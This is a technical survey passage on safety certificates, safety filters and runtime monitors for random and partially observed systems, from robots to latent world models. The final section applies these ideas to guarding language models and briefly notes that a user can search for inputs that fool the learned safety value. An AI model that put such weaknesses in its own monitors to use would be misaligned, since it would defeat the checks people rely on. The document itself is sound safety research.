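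## Certificates for noisy dynamics and noisy sensors, 2023 to 2026

The shields described so far need a finite model. When the state consists of real numbers and the dynamics are random, a designer can instead look for a certificate, which is a function that satisfies inequalities proving a bound on the probability of failure. The proof does not depend on how the function was found, so the function can be a neural network.

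### A function that bounds the risk

Suppose the policy is fixed. A function V of the state proves that the probability of failure is at most 1/b if it meets four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least b in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the unsafe set, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If we stop each run at its first failure, the fourth condition keeps the expected value of V at or below 1. If a run fails with probability p, failures contribute at least p × b to that expected value, so p is at most 1/b. A random quantity that does not rise on average is called a supermartingale, and this bound is Ville's inequality. Prajna and colleagues used it in 2007 to prove the safety of random systems.

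For example, take a walker who steps away from a pit with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. At distance x from the pit, let V(x) = (1/2)ˣ. Its expected value after one step is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x+1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x-1} = \left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\right)\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x} = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{x},$$

so V stays constant on average. It equals 1/32 at distance 5 and 1 in the pit. Multiplying V by 32 gives 1 at the start and b = 32, so a walker who starts at distance 5 falls in with probability at most 1/32, however long the walk lasts. A function that equals 1 everywhere also meets the conditions, but with b = 1 it proves nothing.

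Averaging made the sign of learned safety values depend on how the designer scored a failure. Certificates avoid this problem because only the ratio between their unsafe values and starting values matters, and this ratio translates directly into a probability.

### Forcing arrival at a target

A system that stays safe may still never reach its target. Proving that it also reaches the target requires V to decrease on average by at least some fixed amount at every step outside the target. V cannot go below zero, so with probability 1 the run ends in the target or the unsafe set.

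Suppose the walker's target is at distance 10. The function (1/2)ˣ no longer works because it does not fall on average, but V(x) = 0.6^(x−5) works. Each step multiplies V by 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.956 on average. V equals 1 at distance 5 and about 12.9 in the pit, so the walker reaches the target first with probability at least 1 − 1/12.9, or about 0.92. The true probability is about 0.97. A base closer to 1/2 would give a better bound.

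Some methods use separate functions for safety and for reaching the target. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail because the safety function bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set, even after the agent has reached the target. If the safe set is bounded and the system has Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, every run may eventually leave. The method then proves nothing, even if the agent usually reaches the target first.

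A single function avoids this problem. Cao and colleagues compare several single-function versions, and two of them, including the one in which V falls by a fixed amount on average, require a domain that no disturbance can push the system out of. A bounded domain usually doesn't meet this requirement under Gaussian noise. Truncating the noise can make one that does, but the guarantee then doesn't cover disturbances beyond the cutoff. Another single-function version doesn't need such a domain, but it assumes that, with probability 1, a run eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set.

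### Training a policy and a certificate together

The precursor to this work is a 2008 paper by Alessandro Abate and colleagues on stochastic reachability, the study of how likely random systems with continuous states are to reach a given set of states. They computed the probability of staying safe for k steps from the probability for k − 1 steps, as value iteration does. Doing this numerically usually requires a grid of states, which limits the number of state variables.

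A certificate needs only inequalities, so a program can guess one and check it. Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner, Thomas Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee did this in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023). Their method trains one neural network as the policy and another as the certificate:

1. Train both networks to satisfy the inequalities at a finite set of states.
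2. Check the inequalities over the whole state space.
3. If the check finds violations, add those states to the training set and repeat.

The check covers infinitely many states by using a limit on how fast the functions can change. Suppose the expected change in V varies by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.001 of a grid point. If V falls by more than 0.01 on average at each grid point, it falls on average at every state. The program must also bound each expected value over all possible noise.

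The result is a proof for the given model, whereas a finite number of test runs leaves some uncertainty. If the loop never finds a valid certificate, the policy may be unsafe, the network may be too small, or the grid may be too coarse. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for safety values.

### Continuous time

A stochastic differential equation describes a state that drifts at a rate f while noise of strength g shakes it continuously. For one state variable, the expected rate of change of V is

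$$\mathcal{G}V = f\,V' + \tfrac12 g^2\,V''.$$

The second term accounts for the noise. If a robot at distance x from a pit drifts away at speed 1 and the noise strength g is 1, the function e^(−2x) changes at an expected rate of −2e^(−2x) + 2e^(−2x) = 0. From distance 2, the robot's risk of ever falling in is therefore at most e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Because a continuous path cannot jump over an unsafe boundary region, a proof does not need a domain that the system stays inside despite disturbances.

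Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the check into training. They divide the state space into cells and bound V and its expected rate of change over each whole cell. The training loss sums the worst possible violations. When the loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere, so no separate check is needed.

The bounds are often loose at first. For x between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic places x − x² between −1 and 1, although its true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the interval in half narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.75. The program therefore splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin.

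The method for systems with more variables checks the inequalities only at random states. It keeps all but the last layer of a trained network fixed, so finding the last layer becomes a linear program. The table shows both methods on a family of test systems whose noise depends on the state. The proofs over all cells guarantee a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.95.

| State variables | Cells in the full proof | Time for the full proof | Time with a million random states |
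|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 640 s | 93 s |
| 4 | 61,228 | 4,241 s | 31 s |
| 5 | 342,208 | about 32 hours | 31 s |
| 10 | – | – | 94 s |

An earlier method by Grigory Neustroev and colleagues (2025) ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together for four systems with two or three variables, again with a guarantee of 0.95. The hardest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft that had to change from near-hovering to forward flight, took about 23 hours.

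The sampled results give a much weaker guarantee than their reach-avoid probabilities suggest. For ten variables, the certificate would prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 if its inequalities held everywhere. The samples show only, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the inequalities hold outside a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. If the samples are uniform, a ten-dimensional box with 0.013% of the domain's volume can span 41% of the domain's width in every dimension. The policy could fail on every run if every run has to pass through a region where the inequalities don't hold.

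### Certificates that change with time

For a task with a deadline, the certificate can be a different function for each number of steps left. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) starts from the probability Pₖ(x) of safely reaching the target from state x within k steps. Value iteration computes Pₖ from Pₖ₋₁, beginning with P₀, which is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere.

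P₀ jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the target, which a smooth function can't reproduce. Their certificate R(x, k) may therefore exceed the correct values by an allowance αₖ in the target and the unsafe set, and by a further βₖ at each step elsewhere. If R is at least c in every starting state with H steps left, the reach-avoid probability is at least

$$c - \alpha_H - \sum_{k=1}^{H}\beta_k.$$

With c = 0.99, α_H = 0.01 and an allowance of 0.001 in each of 50 steps, the bound is 0.93. Over 500 steps it falls to 0.48, so small per-step errors matter more when the deadline is far away.

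Mazouz and colleagues use polynomials for R and prove inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 can't be negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Convex optimisation can find such sums without a grid. This version of the method needs polynomial dynamics and noise with a known distribution, so a poor polynomial approximation of the real system would invalidate the bound. The policy may depend on time, in which case the agent needs a clock as memory.

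### Safe sets estimated from data

A program without a model can estimate a safe set from recorded transitions. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The weights are unknown, but linear regression can estimate the expected values the method needs.

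They subtract a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where data are scarce. They then work backwards through the N steps and delete states whose estimated probability of staying inside is too low, until the set stops shrinking. This search can select a set that looks safe only because of chance errors in the data, so the guarantee requires checking the result on a second, independent dataset.

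They tested the resulting shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard task with two state variables in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. With a DQN agent, the number of training runs without any violation rose from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, all 30 shielded runs were also safe, but only 20 reached the goal, compared with 23 without the shield.

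These results do not test the theorem, because its assumptions require nearby states to have nearly the same distribution over next states. MountainCar's equations contain no noise, so each state leads to exactly one next state, and nearby states usually lead to different ones, which violates the assumption. The algorithms as written also use N = 1, and a 99% guarantee for a single step still permits a failure probability of about 63% over 100 steps.

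### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

A proof applies only to the modeled dynamics, so the certified bound can fail if the real system behaves differently. If the walker actually steps away from the pit with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, the function (1/2)ˣ rises by 10% per step on average, and the risk of reaching the pit from distance 5 is about 0.13, four times the certified bound.

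Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, detect such errors with a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. If the certificate is valid, no betting rule can make the wealth grow on average, so the wealth is itself a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ever raising a false alarm.

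In one of their examples, a robot moves 1 cm closer to its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 1 cm otherwise. Suppose the monitor's bet multiplies its wealth by 0.95 after a forward step and by 1.15 after a slip. With these probabilities, the average factor is exactly 1. If ice raises the probability of slipping to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 70 steps.

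The limit on false alarms does not limit missed ones. Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on systems with altered dynamics, 50 times each. When a building lost 12% of its heating power, a monitor that gave more weight to observations from nearby states raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 732 observations, while two monitors without this weighting never raised one. In another system, a 5% loss of control input violated the certificate at every step, but each monitor missed it in more than half the runs. With a 20% loss, all monitors detected every violation, but the median delay was more than 1,300 observations, so a fast failure could happen long before the alarm.

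### Control barrier functions

All these methods assume that the policy sees the state. To extend them to noisy sensors, control engineers often start from a control barrier function. This is a function h that is non-negative exactly in the states we want to stay in, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

for a fixed a > 0. Suppose a robot can set its speed directly and h is its distance from a wall. With a = 1 per second, it may approach at up to 5 m/s from 5 metres away and at up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away. It therefore slows down as it approaches and never hits the wall. A safety filter replaces any proposed action that violates the inequality with the closest one that satisfies it. For many robots this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to run the filter in real time.

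Random motion makes the condition harder to meet. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) cites a version for stochastic differential equations that guarantees safety with probability 1. This version uses a function that grows without limit near the boundary, such as 1/h, where h is the distance to the wall. If the noise has strength 0.3, a robot near the wall must be able to move away at about 0.09/h, which is 9 m/s at 1 cm and 90 m/s at 1 mm. No real robot can meet this condition all the way to the wall, so the guarantee fails.

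### Bounding the estimation error

Sensor errors cause failures even when the barrier function is correct. If the robot overestimates its distance from the wall by 0.3 metres, the filter lets it hit the wall at 0.3 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible error from the estimated distance would fix this, but a useful limit on the error may be unknown.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, estimate a limit on the state-estimation error by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose we record 99 runs with equipment that measures the true state, and note the largest estimation error in each. If a new run comes from the same process, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors with probability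 at least 0.95, whatever the error distribution.

The estimation error can grow between measurements, so the method also needs a limit on its growth. For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 metres at a measurement, and then grows each second by at most its current size plus 0.5 metres. After 0.1 seconds, it can reach about 0.16 metres. The method enlarges obstacles by this amount, computes a safety value for the estimated state, and turns that value into a barrier function. The filter then has at least the chosen probability of keeping the real state safe until a deadline. The computation uses a grid, so it only works for systems with a few variables.

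The guarantee is an average over runs. If 4% of runs take place in fog and the estimator always fails there, a 95% guarantee can still hold even if every foggy run crashes. The guarantee also requires that the calibration runs and the new run come from the same process, with the same policy and filter. Installing a filter changes where the robot goes, which changes the estimator's errors. Errors recorded without the filter may therefore be smaller than those that occur with it. Recording new errors with the filter installed changes the error bound, which in turn changes the filter.

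The agent's memory is in the estimator, which combines past measurements into one estimate of the state. For the car that measures only its distance from a wall, the estimate would include the speed. But if the state could be either of two distant possibilities, an estimate with a single error bound must have a bound large enough to cover both.

### Barriers and targets in belief space

A belief can represent separate possibilities. Vahs and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter, which stores thousands of possible states, moves each one according to the dynamics, and resamples them after each measurement to favour those that fit it. Listing the coordinates of all particles gives a vector with more than 10,000 numbers, which serves as the state for three components:

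- A **reference policy** steers the average of the particles towards the target.
- An **information-gathering policy** changes the reference action when the robot is too uncertain. It uses a function that is positive while the uncertainty is too high and whose expected value shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. They learn this function by reinforcement learning.
- A **safety filter** uses a barrier function on the belief to limit the probability of entering the unsafe set before a deadline.

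Earlier filters of this kind limited the risk separately at each moment, so the total risk could be much larger. The new filter limits the total risk over the whole period up to the deadline.

Conformal prediction, applied to the particles, gives a measure of uncertainty. With 2,000 particles, the 1,901st smallest distance from their average becomes the radius of a ball centered on that average. The true state lies in this ball with probability at least 0.95. In a one-dimensional example, a robot starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and has a sensor that detects only whether it is within 0.1 of the origin. The radius falls below 0.1 shortly after four seconds. If such a ball lies entirely inside the target, the robot has reached the target with probability at least 0.95.

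This calculation assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true even with many particles. Resampling copies some particles and deletes others. If 2,000 particles descend from ten and have hardly moved apart, they carry little more information than ten samples, but a 95% bound needs at least 19. If the filter has deleted every particle near the true state, the remaining ones may form a small ball that does not contain it.

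Vahs and colleagues prove that the probability of being in the target eventually reaches the chosen level if the information-gathering function is valid and the reference policy works whenever the estimation error is small. But their policy stops requiring uncertainty to decrease once the robot knows its position well enough. If the only landmark is far from the target, the robot may become uncertain again on the way, return to the landmark, and repeat this without ever reaching the target.

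The method was tested in simulation and on a space-robotics platform that located itself by detecting impacts with walls. It ran in real time and was safer and more successful than existing planners for POMDPs with safety constraints.

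## Safe sets in the internal states of learned models, since 2025

A particle filter needs a list of the state variables and a model of how they change. Both are hard to write down for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag bends and where its contents lie, and the cameras show neither directly. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead train a neural network to summarise the camera images, then compute a safe set for these summaries.

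### How a latent safety filter works

The network is a world model, which learns from recorded experience to predict the outcome of an action. Its encoder compresses observations into a vector called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The latent state serves as the agent's memory. Nakamura and colleagues use two architectures. In the first, the encoder combines each new image with the previous prediction, so information can persist indefinitely. In the second, the transition model receives only the last three frames, so it loses anything that was visible only in earlier frames.

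The method has four steps:

1. Train the world model on recorded runs, including some that end in failure.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed. Train a classifier that gives latent states a positive score if they are safe and a negative score if they are failures.
3. Learn a safety value by reinforcement learning, using the discounted equation from 2019 with the classifier's score as the margin. The agent practises inside the world model's predictions, so this step causes no real failures. It also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value.
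4. At runtime, predict the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its safety value is above a small threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the fallback policy.

The classifier detects only failures that have already happened, while the safety value should also detect those that have become unavoidable. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed run, the safety value was negative by step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not report a failure until step 28, when they were lying on the table.

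### Results on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid computation gives the correct safe set. Their filter received only images and the car's heading. It misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A safety value learned from the true state misclassified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which the car could stay safe, the image-based fallback policy kept it safe 240 times, and the policy based on the true state did so 246 times.

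The table shows the results for the green block over 50 runs. The task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling a red block. The risk-limit method estimates the discounted risk of failure and overrides actions when that estimate exceeds a limit.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
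| With risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The world model for the bag of sweets learned from 1,300 runs with a real arm. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled. The filter was then tested with a policy that lifted the bag by its closed end, as human demonstrators had done while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A policy trained on careful demonstrations spilled one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

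Four spills in fifteen runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true spill rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the learned value can all be wrong. When the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation averages their values, so a positive value again does not correspond to any particular probability of failure.

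A new constraint normally requires learning a new safety value. *AnySafe*, by Sankalp Agrawal and colleagues, instead takes the constraint as an input, so a user can supply an image of the outcome to avoid. Earlier methods could take constraints from language, but only if a designer had already defined the relevant state variables. Other researchers transfer a control barrier function from a simple system to a more complex robot and add a margin for the difference between the two.

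### Predictions outside the training data

The filter for the bag of sweets also worked when the researchers changed the bag's colour or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer than the bags in the training data. The encoder probably recognised them as bags of sweets, but the transition model had not been trained on how they move.

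Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of how gaps in a world model's training data lead to dangerous errors. Their model had no data on a car entering a certain failure region. When they simulated a run into this region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Reinforcement learning on these predictions then gives a high safety value to states that lead to a crash.

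Their method, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures. It trains several networks, each starting from different random weights, to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. Each network also predicts how random the outcome is, and the method subtracts this randomness from the total spread of the predictions. The remainder, u, measures disagreement due to missing data. The margin becomes

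$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's score for the latent state z, ε is the largest disagreement allowed, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or the disagreement is too large. The safety value therefore also warns of states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar situations.

A world model can predict a latent state that resembles its training data even when the action does not, so checking only the predicted state would not be enough. In a test with a car whose training data contained no failures, a filter based on this check detected only 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe. The result depended strongly on the threshold ε, and UNISafe detected only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3.

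They also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, plain variance of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

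Plain variance gave slightly fewer failures but left many more tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also failed less often than the original filter when both had to correct 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower.

UNISafe sets ε by conformal prediction, calibrated on recorded runs that resemble the training data. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't limit how often the filter makes the opposite error, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

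### Errors that only show up in operation

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a car that learned on a normal surface and then drove over a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between the networks stayed low everywhere, and the filter that relied on it did not stop the car from hitting an obstacle.

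The proposed filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. The size of recent prediction errors determines the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then uses the lowest safety value it can find inside this ball. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, so the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

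Cao and Bansal prove a bound on the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With a target of 10%, a calibration tolerance of 5%, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a run of 200 steps, the bound is about 25%. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level for runs that resemble the calibration runs. It does not limit the probability of failure, because even a small share of steps may include the one at which a crash becomes unavoidable.

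Even a perfect world model leaves some uncertainty. When a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, the outcome may depend on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras don't show. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore brings back the opponent from two-player games. At each step, the opponent replaces the world model's prediction with the worst one from a set of similar predictions, and the robot chooses its action to guard against that prediction.

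In a latent space, this can be far too pessimistic, because the opponent might choose a vector that corresponds to no physical situation. Seo and Bajcsy therefore exclude latent states that look unfamiliar and use conformal prediction to choose the size of the set. On a real robot arm, their safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, where the robot chose among several sampled actions, the same idea raised its success rate from 35% to 70%.

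### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

A world model can predict its own latent states accurately even if they leave out something that safety depends on. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated this with two cooking tasks on a real robot arm.

In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. An ordinary colour camera hardly shows temperature. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it used the model trained with infrared, but left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when it used the colour-only model.

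Infrared images removed an estimated 80% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and colour images removed 22%. Classification accuracy differed much less, at 97% for infrared and 87% for colour, because most images in the data were safe and even a classifier that always output "safe" would have scored well.

The repair kept colour images as the world model's only input but trained the model to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The robot then needed no infrared camera in operation, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it still could not time this accurately. Wax counted as too hot when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera acted at an average brightness of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), and the repaired filter acted at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). The repaired filter had learned that lifting the pan helps,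 but colour images contain no more information about temperature than before.

Memory might have helped with the timing. If the wax always starts at the same temperature, an agent can estimate how hot the wax is by counting the seconds it has been on the hotplate, as the blind robot counts its steps before plugging in. A recurrent world model could learn to do this, but training it only to predict colour images does little to encourage it.

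In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling any. The camera shows a spill clearly once it happens but gives no warning, and memory of earlier images does not help if none of them shows the contents. The filter predicted the probability of a spill over the next 16 steps. Using the camera alone, it gave a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

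Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills. This required blocking any sequence with a predicted probability above 0.02 for the camera-only filter and above 0.24 for the filter with the touch sensor.

| Filter | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pouring allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch sensor | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

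Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the one without the touch sensor achieved this by blocking most of the harmless attempts.

### When no monitor can help

How much a missing quantity matters depends on how it changes over time. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) study a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, where the encoder keeps only x₁. The true margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, but the filter computes 1 − x₁. Suppose x₁ stays at 0.5, so the filter always outputs 0.5, while x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at the rate 0.5 − a·x₂.

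| Value of a | What x₂ does | Lowest true margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never exceeds 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| 0 or below | can grow without limit | no lower limit |

Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect as the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference state to any reachable state with the same latent state. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, it is 0.4 in the first row. A designer who knows this number can subtract it from the filter's value to get a valid lower bound, provided that the filter's value is no higher than the true margin at the reference state and the world model's predictions are exact. An earlier result by Lutkus and colleagues required a margin for prediction errors, which is added to the fiber defect. In the last row the fiber defect is infinite, and no function of the latent state can certify safety.

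Remembering past latent states does not help in that case. Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and a is negative. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and the system is safe forever. If it starts slightly above 0, it grows until the system fails. Both runs produce the same latent states and actions at every moment, so a monitor with unlimited memory cannot distinguish them. The world model also predicts every latent state perfectly in both runs, so a filter that adapts to prediction errors would not react.

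Mootz and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. They used an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs had identical latent histories, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

They then trained 30 pairs of encoders, with one encoder in each pair also trained to preserve the cart's position. This extra training reduced the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the margin is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. The better encoders could not be identified from their prediction errors, which were slightly larger on average. Because the estimates come from a limited number of samples, they can show that an encoder is bad but not that it is good.

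### Measuring how much a filter must block

If a safe state and an unsafe state share one latent state, a filter has to treat them alike, just as a memoryless policy has to treat two states alike when they look the same. If an action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter must either block it in both or allow it in both.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compute this overlap from recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. They group similar latent states and actions into cells because, in practice, no two recorded images have exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

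For example, suppose one cell has 30 safe actions and one hazardous action, and another has 70 safe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the first cell to stop the hazard, so it also blocks 30 of the 100 safe actions. The overlap is 0.30. The same reasoning, applied to every cell, proves that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can block while stopping every recorded hazard.

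One experiment compared three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The ball's sensors measure its position and speed, but only the camera shows a block placed at random in the maze. The first filter uses the world model's latent state, the second uses the latent state of a world model that also learned from safety labels, and the third uses the output of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

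| Latent state used | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

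Another test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's own latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, although the block was visible in the images. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of pairs. A world model that learns only to predict its own next latent state can ignore the block without making its predictions worse.

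The 2% limit is again an average. The filter that ignored the block met the limit because most hazards in the data involved walls, but it accepted more than 15% of the hazards the block caused. The limit also applies to the random actions in the recorded data, and a planner may choose different actions.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of groups of latent states from 100 to 200, the overlap fell to about 0.85 for the world model's own latent state and 0.37 for the separate encoder. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be 0 for any encoder. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not limit the performance of a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The results also depend on the classifier. The same type of classifier blocked 25.9% of safe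 actions when given the full state, more than with the separate encoder, even though the full state contains everything relevant. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

### Language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token it computes vectors of internal activations, which can serve as the latent state. In September 2025, Sathwik Karnik and Somil Bansal applied reachability analysis to these vectors in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. A month later, Ravi Pandya and colleagues extended the approach to language models that act on a user's behalf in *From Refusal to Recovery*.

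| | Robot with cameras | Text generation | Language model as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | latent state computed from images | activations for the text so far | the model's representation of the situation |
| Action | movement of the arm | small change to the activations | an output, such as a driving decision |
| Failure set | spilled sweets | harmful text | a collision or bankruptcy |

Karnik and Bansal learn a safety value that estimates how harmful the rest of a text will become. They use it to warn of harmful text several tokens in advance, and to change the model's activations slightly when the value gets too low. On toxicity benchmarks with several language models, they report earlier and more accurate warnings than existing detectors, and fewer harmful texts without a loss of coherence or variety.

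Pandya and colleagues note that most guardrails respond to a harmful output by refusing to act. Refusing can itself be dangerous, for example when the model is controlling a moving car. Their guardrail instead replaces a risky output with a safer one, as a robot's fallback policy does. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while they still performed their tasks.

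Text is easier than robotics in one respect, because the program has access to the whole text so far and adding a chosen token has only one possible result. However, a safety value computed only from the activations at the latest token may miss information, because later tokens can also depend on activations from earlier ones. Two texts with the same activations at the latest token could therefore continue differently. For an agent that acts in the world, relevant facts such as a bank balance or another driver's intention may also be missing from its input.

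The guarantees of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability do not carry over to these systems. In the original theory, the failure set is given and the value function solves an exact equation, but here people or a classifier decide which texts count as harmful, and training only approximates the value. The original theory also covers every move an opponent can make, whereas a learned safety value is reliable at best for situations similar to its training data. A user trying to get harmful text from a model can search for inputs on which the classifier or the safety value is wrong.
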